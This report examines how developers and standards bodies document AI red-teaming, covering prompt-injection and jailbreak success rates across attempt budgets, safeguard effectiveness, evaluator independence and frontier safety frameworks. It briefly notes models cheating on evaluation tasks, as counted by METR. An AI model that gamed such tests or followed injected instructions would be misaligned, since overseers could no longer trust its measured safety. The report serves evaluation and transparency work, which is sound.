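The standard measures only how well a developer reports a test. A badly designed test can score well, and so can a test with an unvalidated judge if the report briefly explains why the judge wasn't validated. McCaslin and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that readers can allow for a weakness they know about. Developers may also leave out dangerous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

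Everything has to be in the model report itself. This saves readers from searching several papers, but a developer gets no credit for a log published elsewhere, however complete.

The team had five people score two recent model reports using a near-final draft. This was to check that different reviewers would reach similar conclusions, and the team then clarified the wording.

### Applying STREAM to an adaptive search

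McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to extend fairly easily to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but they warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, but there is no equivalent advice for red-teaming.

If the hotel tester reported the search under STREAM anyway, readers would learn the assistant's version, its safeguards, the number of secrets, the judge and the limit of ten replies. None of the 28 criteria concerns seeds, an attacker model or a stopping rule. The tester might describe the attacker model under the elicitation criteria, but STREAM would not require that model's exact version or instructions.

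The team's invented example of good reporting shows why the stopping rule matters. Its evaluators draw five replies per question and keep the highest-scoring one. If a question scores low at first, they draw up to three more replies with different wording. If these are in addition to the original five, drawing all three raises the overall chance of success from 23% to 34% for a question with a 5% chance per reply. The example describes the extra attempts but doesn't define a low score, so another team would have to guess when to continue.

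The requirement on runs is also ambiguous, because its heading refers to the number of runs "conducted" but the detailed text specifies the number included in the reported statistics. Suppose a search finds twenty of the fifty secrets on average, with the standard deviation of 3.5 calculated earlier. A developer who runs it ten times and reports only the four lowest results would show a success rate of about 34% instead of 40%, and could truthfully state that the statistics cover four runs. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by giving both numbers.

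STREAM comes closest to pre-registration in two of its criteria. For full credit on one, a report must state whether the evaluators set the score thresholds for a worrying capability before or after running the test. The other covers what findings would show the report's conclusions to be wrong, and whether the evaluators registered those conditions in advance. Both help readers judge how evaluators interpreted a score, but evaluators could meet both and still stop the search whenever the results looked good.

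### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March. A final version probably hadn't appeared by July, since guidance published that month by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft.

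The draft covers only automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. It does not cover CAISI's hijacking experiment, because the red-teamers wrote new attacks for the model they were testing.

A companion report from February 2026, NIST AI 800-3, is about statistics. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its expected accuracy on questions of that kind. To estimate the second, it uses a mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In its simplest form:

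logit(chance that model m answers question i correctly) = aₘ + bᵢ

Here aₘ is the AI model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. The statistical model treats the bᵢ as random draws from a bell curve, so the results can apply to questions that the benchmark doesn't contain. NIST tested this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

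The distinction matters for red-teaming too. The hotel assistant always gives up twelve of its fifty secrets, gives up sixteen others half the time, and never reveals the remaining twenty-two. After four complete searches, the standard error of the success rate is 2 percentage points for those fifty secrets and 6 points for secrets of that kind in general. Running forty searches instead would cut the first figure to 0.6 points but the second only to 5.7, and reducing the second much further would require testing more secrets.

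The calculation counts complete searches because attempts within an adaptive search aren't independent. NIST's statistics therefore apply to adaptive testing only if the tester repeats the whole search, which a benchmark evaluator has no reason to do.

### The International Network's guidance

The Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and covers capability elicitation in more depth. It excludes all red-teaming, including automated red-teaming that counts refusals. But under one clause that applies to adaptive search, evaluators who tried to jailbreak a model while measuring its capabilities should document their methods and the effects.

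Its advice on records would suit an adaptive search well. Evaluators should keep:

- full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and separate logs of the judge's assessments;
- the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings;
- a label on each log showing whether it comes from a debugging run, a development run or the final test.

The labels would have exposed the four-runs-out-of-ten problem, as long as the evaluator kept all the logs and outsiders could see them. The guidance also asks evaluators to validate the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and to state how they combined several attempts at one item.

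The document doesn't ask for a stopping rule or details of an attacker model. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice, but the main text doesn't list it among the steps. The document also doesn't specify which of the recommended steps an evaluator with little money should do first, so an evaluator who can't afford them all has no agreed minimum.

The Network's members haven't settled what to publish, either. AISI's open questions include how much evaluators can disclose about their methods without helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities, and how flexible a common report template should be, since evaluations differ so much. A Canadian government page, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, begins by asking evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it addresses, and which contexts the results apply to.

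### The EU Code of Practice and state laws

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply. The article doesn't list what the documentation must contain. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

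The Code's safety and security chapter is more specific about elicitation than about records of individual searches. Signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what realistic misusers could achieve. This standard rises as attackers improve, so a search that met it in 2025 may no longer do so. Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

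As the Network's guidance notes, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test supports its conclusion under the test conditions, and external validity means that the result holds outside them. Reproducibility is harder to apply to an adaptive search. If a developer's search meets 40% of goals and the Commission's contractor gets 32%, somebody has to decide whether the two results are consistent, and the Commission can't tell if the developer reports only one run.

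Under the Code, the model report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but do little to check its verdicts. If the judge were wrong about a tenth of the replies, there would be only a 41% chance that five samples included a mistake. According to an unofficial guide, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also describe external evaluations in the report and keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. If those records include full replies, outsiders with access could rescore an old search long after the provider retires the model.

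In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts the published version must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no replication requirement.

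### ISO/IEC, the AI Evaluator Forum and the Frontier Model Forum

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a specification on red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, which they registered as a project in April 2025. Its scope covers definitions, the choice of objectives and attack vectors, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, in line with an existing series of software-testing standards. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage, on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

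The guidance is meant to be "technology-agnostic", so it may include little about settings specific to language models, such as temperature or an attacker model's instructions. A related project, Part 8, is more relevant to adaptive search. It covers systems that turn text prompts into text, and ISO/IEC says it will include red-teaming, the interpretation of results and best practices for documentation. A working group has prepared a draft. By the end of 2025, the only published part relevant to either project was a general overview of testing AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

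The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for outside evaluators, has focused on the evaluators' independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, has more than 100 signatories. The letter calls on companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them keep full editorial control, and on evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access, and the terms of the evaluation. Disclosing access would tell readers what the evaluators could see, which the other instruments mostly leave out, but the letter doesn't include fields for budgets or judges.

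Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is too weak even on independence. In his invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

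The example shows gaps in the rules but is not evidence that any real evaluator has changed a result. Still, the incentive he describes would affect an adaptive search more than a fixed test suite, because an evaluator who wants to please the developer can stop the search early. An evaluator who stopped after 50 failed attempts instead of 300 could truthfully report that the attack never worked. Pre-registration would make it much harder to do this unnoticed.

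The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, publishes non-binding guidance. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) divides assessments into three types. Relative assessments compare a model's scores with a reference, and need well-chosen benchmarks and standardised settings. Bottleneck assessments test the abilities that experts consider most important to a threat. Threat simulations imitate a realistic scenario, and the Forum wants them large enough to detect meaningful effects. An adaptive search fits most naturally in the third type, which emphasises realism more than standardised settings. Choosing between equal and best elicitation involves the same trade-off.

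Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors to confirm their evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the companies. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks NIST to add a separate appendix for advanced general-purpose AI to a planned testing standard, and cites the Forum's own reports as a source of practices. If NIST agrees, the companies' voluntary advice could become part of the standard that others use to judge them. An earlier Forum brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, recommends testing the whole system as well as the underlying model, because safeguards change how the system behaves. A report that follows this advice would need two sets of results, each with its own list of safeguards.

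The table compares the three most detailed instruments with the fields of a search record.

| Field | STREAM (voluntary) | International Network (voluntary) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary; supports compliance with the AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Number of runs and limits on tokens or time, for full credit; expert hours spent on getting around safeguards | Number of attempts per item; reasoning effort | State-of-the-art elicitation, matched to realistic misusers |
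| Seeds | Not listed, though temperature is | Not listed, but all relevant settings belong in the record | General requirement of reproducibility |
| Attacker model | No separate field | Methods and effects of any jailbreaking | No separate field |
| Stopping rule | Not listed; says whether score thresholds came before or after the test | Not listed; the glossary recommends preregistration | General requirement of reproducibility |
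| Judge | Model, instructions and agreement with people | Validation against people, and its own logs | Description of the scoring |
| Logs | One example item and reply | Full logs, labelled by type of run | At least five random samples per evaluation; detailed records kept for ten years |

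## What do developers and outside evaluators report in practice?

Few rules dictate how to report a search, so published documents are the best evidence of current practice. Developers publish most of their red-teaming and elicitation results in system cards, and outside evaluators publish some reports of their own. Whether a reader can compare a figure with others depends mainly on how precisely the document specifies the target and the amount of searching that produced the figure.

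### The target and its safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released two products with the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that the company's evaluations use the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise, and that each section names the configuration it covers. Outside testers evaluated different versions of the model, some with harmlessness training and some without.

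This is close to what a checker needs, but it leaves unclear which safeguards the model had. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in the high-risk fields, but in the evaluations section it describes the model as having none.

The configuration can change a result severalfold. VentureBeat reports, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, that an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded at prompt injection (the kind of agent hijacking that CAISI tested) on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment without Anthropic's safeguards, and on 2.09% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of malicious coding and computer use without the extra safeguards that customers would meet. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison, but this result reflects the model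 more than the product customers use.

Other developers identify the target less exactly. xAI ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Any changes made before release may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell what they were. Testers sometimes have to name the mode as well as the version. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two modes in which customers can run that model.

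The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what developers disclose about their tests of dangerous capabilities. The comparison includes whether the final round of tests used the version the company released. Some entries show that it did, and others read "Not Mentioned".

System cards can also misstate which model or reasoning effort produced a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several charts and corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". The list lets readers who copied the old labels see what changed and when.

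### Success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some cards now report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

If every search had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would be 38% within ten attempts and over 99% within 100. The actual rate within 100 attempts was 63%, so difficulty varied widely, and more than a third of the searches were still failing. Feng and colleagues' formula for extrapolating best-of-K rates, fitted to the reported rates at ten and 100 attempts, predicts about 79% at 1,000. This is only a rough guide because it assumes independent attempts and no impossible goals, but readers could not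 make even a rough estimate from a card with a single figure.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports attack results separately by the environment an agent works in. According to VentureBeat, attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Against an agent operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on, they succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

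Safeguards can look much more effective against one attempt than against many. On Opus 4.8, they stopped about 70% of the single attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time without safeguards and 88% of the time with them, a reduction of only 12%. Real goals differ in difficulty, so the true success rates would be lower, but customers whose attackers can retry need the comparison over many attempts.

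Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Opus 5's results on a newer benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI). Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The figures at 15 attempts are more informative, because the difference on one attempt could be due to chance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If each attack had run only once, 0.2% and 0.5% would correspond to two and six successes, and two equally robust models would differ by at least that much more than a quarter of the time.

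### Expert hours to a first success

Anthropic says in the cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How much this finding means depends on how hard people looked, which for human red-teamers is most naturally measured in hours.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming. Nobody found a universal jailbreak (one approach that works on most of the forbidden questions) that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. If the chance of success per hour is constant, 3,000 hours without a success put the 95% upper limit at about one success per 1,000 hours. Ten equally skilled people who each spent another 100 hours could therefore have up to a 63% chance of finding one.

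The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its red-teamers took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

Such times are easy for customers to understand, but a single time per model is a noisy measurement. With a constant chance of success per hour, the times for two equally robust models differ by a factor of r or more, in either direction, with probability:

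2 / (1 + r)

Half the time, luck alone will make one model appear to take at least three times as long to break as the other. It would produce a 40-fold difference about 5% of the time, so the institute's result is reasonable evidence of improvement. Several testers working separately on each model would give better evidence. The report should also state the testers' experience, because a tester who has just broken the previous model may need less time for the next one.

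### Attackers rerun on each release

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it used regression tests to check that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models on the same set, so the comparison is better than one between figures from separate system cards. But if the set includes jailbreaks that testers found on Sol or its predecessors, it is biased in Astra's favour, as any replay of old attacks favours the newer model. OpenAI also compared the two models on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and that comparison could have the same bias if the requests were collected while people were using older models.

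The 91.5% figure also doesn't measure how Astra would do against a persistent attacker. If the remaining 8.5% is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, ten attempts at each request could succeed on anywhere from 8.5% of requests (if Astra always fails on the same ones) to 59% (if the chance is the same for every request).

OpenAI uses its latest internal attackers, so a comparison with an earlier card would reflect changes in both the model and the attackers, unless OpenAI also ran the new attackers on Sol.

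Anthropic's system cards have included tests with adaptive attackers for several releases. The table of contents of the Opus 4.6 card lists a section on these tests, divided by type of environment, and a later card adds a live bug bounty. VentureBeat reports that for the browser tests of Opus 4.8, professional red-teamers worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training.

Developers can get very misleading results if they only replay old attacks. NIST reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was significantly more robust than its predecessor against attacks used in earlier tests, but CAISI's newly written attacks worked well against it.

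### Comparing successive cards from one developer

The table lists published results of each kind and what they count.

| Publisher and model | Target | Source of the attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent facing prompt injections | Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent on a graphical interface, extended thinking on | Prompt-injection attacks | Without safeguards, 17.8% at 1 attempt and 78.6% at 200; with them, 57.1% at 200 |
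| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, thinking on | Gray Swan's adaptive attacker | 7.03% at 1 attempt without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Agent in 28 scenarios | IPI benchmark, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% at 1 attempt, 2.0% at 15 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The model's own refusals | OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% of requests refused; no number of attempts accompanies the figure |
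| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agent in simulated office tasks | Red-teamers' attacks written for this model | 81% on held-out tasks, against 11% for the best existing attack |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final version or one with fewer restrictions; METR doesn't say which | No attacker; software tasks on METR's scaffold | Three time horizons, two of them with 95% intervals |

The reported single-attempt success rate for prompt injections is 23 times lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.5, but the two figures are not comparable because the benchmark changed. TechFeed reports that Anthropic dropped the earlier benchmark after its models came close to the best possible result on it. The limit on attempts also changed, from 100 for Opus 4.5 to 200 for Opus 4.6 and 15 for Opus 5.

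Replacing a saturated benchmark is sensible, and Anthropic kept the models comparable by testing older ones on the new benchmark. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 was measured on the same benchmark with the same limit on attempts. Readers should therefore compare models within a single card, and use figures from older cards only if the newer card confirms that the test is the same.

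Many of the comparisons are qualitative. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to Fable 5.1's. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5.1 announced in November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the new model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

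A developer's claim that a new model's safeguards are comparable to the previous model's is hard to check without knowing the smallest difference the tests could have detected. If the success rate of attacks rose by a fifth with each release, and each rise was too small for the tests to detect, the developer could truthfully make this claim every time, even though the rate would have roughly doubled after four releases. Including the same old model in every comparison would reveal the increase.

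Google's frontier safety page says that its safety reports contain the full evaluation results and its model cards summarise them. In July 2026, the page listed a report for Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

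By then, Google had published cards for several newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, last updated on 13 October 2026, lists a card for the current flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. A card can also depend on an earlier one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's known limitations. A reader comparing two Google models may therefore need four or five documents, and has to check whether a result in an older one still applies.

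### Comparing developers

Figures from different developers' cards are rarely comparable, since the developers measure different things. The figures VentureBeat set side by side, for example, can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic reported that its model prevented 96% of prompt injections in tool use, or 99.4% with additional safeguards. OpenAI gave its o3 and o4-mini models a score of 0.86 for obeying the system's instructions over the developer's when they conflict. Fujitsu's own assessment found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of the injection attacks it tried.

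Anthropic's system cards include scores for other developers' models. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that these scores generally come from those developers' published results or public leaderboards, and that it ran only some of the evaluations itself. Unless the scaffold and budget match, score differences in a table that mixes the two sources may reflect the test setup rather than the models, as they may when comparing separate cards.

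The IPI benchmark is a better basis for comparing models because it gives every model the same attacks. Schneier quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The other models' rates are eight to ten times that of Opus 5, which is too large a gap to come from small differences in settings.

Anthropic calls the benchmark external, but TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed it jointly with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. A developer that helps build a test knows more than its rivals about what scores well on it, even if it never trains on the attacks. The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks, so a low score shows resistance to those attacks but not to new ones written for Opus 5.

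Government evaluators are better placed to compare companies because they don't sell a model. According to NIST, an evaluation by CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. Because CAISI is American, readers in other countries may still want to see the method.

### What readers learn from outside evaluators

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested Opus 5.5 before release. On external testing of AI research ability, the summary of the system card reports only that the findings were "consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion.

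That phrase gives readers much less information than a report by the evaluator would. The developer's conclusion could be consistent with a test that found nothing in two days or one that found nothing in two months. METR's own report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three time horizons, one for each way of counting cheating, so readers could see that the result depended on a choice that a one-line summary would have hidden.

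Cheating also affects comparisons between evaluators. NIST suggests that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes in their tasks, and set clear rules in the prompts. It also asks for standard expectations for each benchmark about which tools and actions a model may use. If one evaluator permits an internet search and another counts it as cheating, their scores for the same model can differ even if neither made a mistake.

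In his review of Google's Gemini 3 documents, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company did not name its external testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm what it had written.

### What the developers' frameworks promise

A system card describes what a developer did for one model, while a frontier safety framework is the developer's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from all its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

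Several criteria bear directly on adaptive testing.

| What the framework should contain | Highest scores | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to think that elicitation is thorough enough to match real attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| A schedule for repeating evaluations | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| An allowance for later gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
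| Replication of capability tests by third parties | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Outside involvement is at the company's discretion |
| Replication of safeguard tests by third parties | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Ten between 0% and 10% |
| A measurable threshold for safeguards | None above 10% | |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | None | All twelve at 0% |

In the best frameworks, the promises about elicitation are among the strongest, but five of the twelve companies make none. OpenAI scored 90% because it described several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that elicitation should match what realistic attackers can do, but gave no numbers. Naver, which is not one of the largest laboratories, also made a specific promise to run new evaluations every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance.

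Anthropic publishes a 2.0% prompt injection success rate for Opus 5, but no framework in the study specifies what rate would have been too high. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of a measurable threshold. Such a rule would also have to state the number of attempts. If it applied to prompt injection, Opus 5 would pass at one attempt (0.2%) and fail at 15 (2.0%).

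Stelling and colleagues note that they assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, that their scoring involves judgment, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. The frameworks also keep changing, and Google published version 3.1 of its own in April 2026, after the study. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't hold a company to a practice than that the company neglects it.

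Samadi's more recent *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including the report on Meta's Muse Spark. It examines whether a reader can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Samadi finds that when this chain breaks, the document may still be candid and useful, but the reader gets a summary of the company's judgment that only partly shows the basis for its decision. This is one author's reading of a small set of documents, several of them old, but it matches the problem with "comparably robust" and "consistent with", where the judgment is published without the evidence for it.

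### Reasons for saying less

Developers have sometimes argued that a model doesn't need a full report. In 2025, after criticism of a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

Fortune reports that an AI governance expert warned on X that Google might therefore stop releasing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model. The evidence on whether results transfer between versions is mixed. An old report can remain informative if the new version is as similar to the old one as the models Chang and colleagues compared from one pretraining run were to each other. But in Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 gave in to persuasion far more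 often than Fable 5. A single report for the family would have missed this change, though the newer attacker model may explain part of it.

Time is another reason. Outside testers may get access only shortly before release, and a careful report takes longer to write than the test takes to run. Mowshowitz accepts that detailed reports may have to come later, but says named testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release and state whether they saw anything alarming. A developer could also publish how many hours each outside team had, which requires no extra testing.

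Security and confidentiality are the strongest reasons to withhold attack text, transcripts and the details of filters. They justify much less secrecy about other fields, such as the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the number of complete runs and the judge's error rates, which give an attacker little help. Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts for several models. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that once one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

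Running a whole search four or more times on each model takes considerable money and time shortly before a release, but publishing the success-versus-budget curve for those searches adds almost nothing to either.

Companies also have a reason to report fewer attempts, though they are unlikely to give it. Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks on some models succeeded as much as 92% of the time. But because the published results went up to 100 attempts, The Decoder could add in its headline that the model "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". Reporting only the single-attempt rate of 4.7% would probably have led to kinder coverage. As long as each developer chooses its own number of attempts, the most informative system card can make its model look the least secure.
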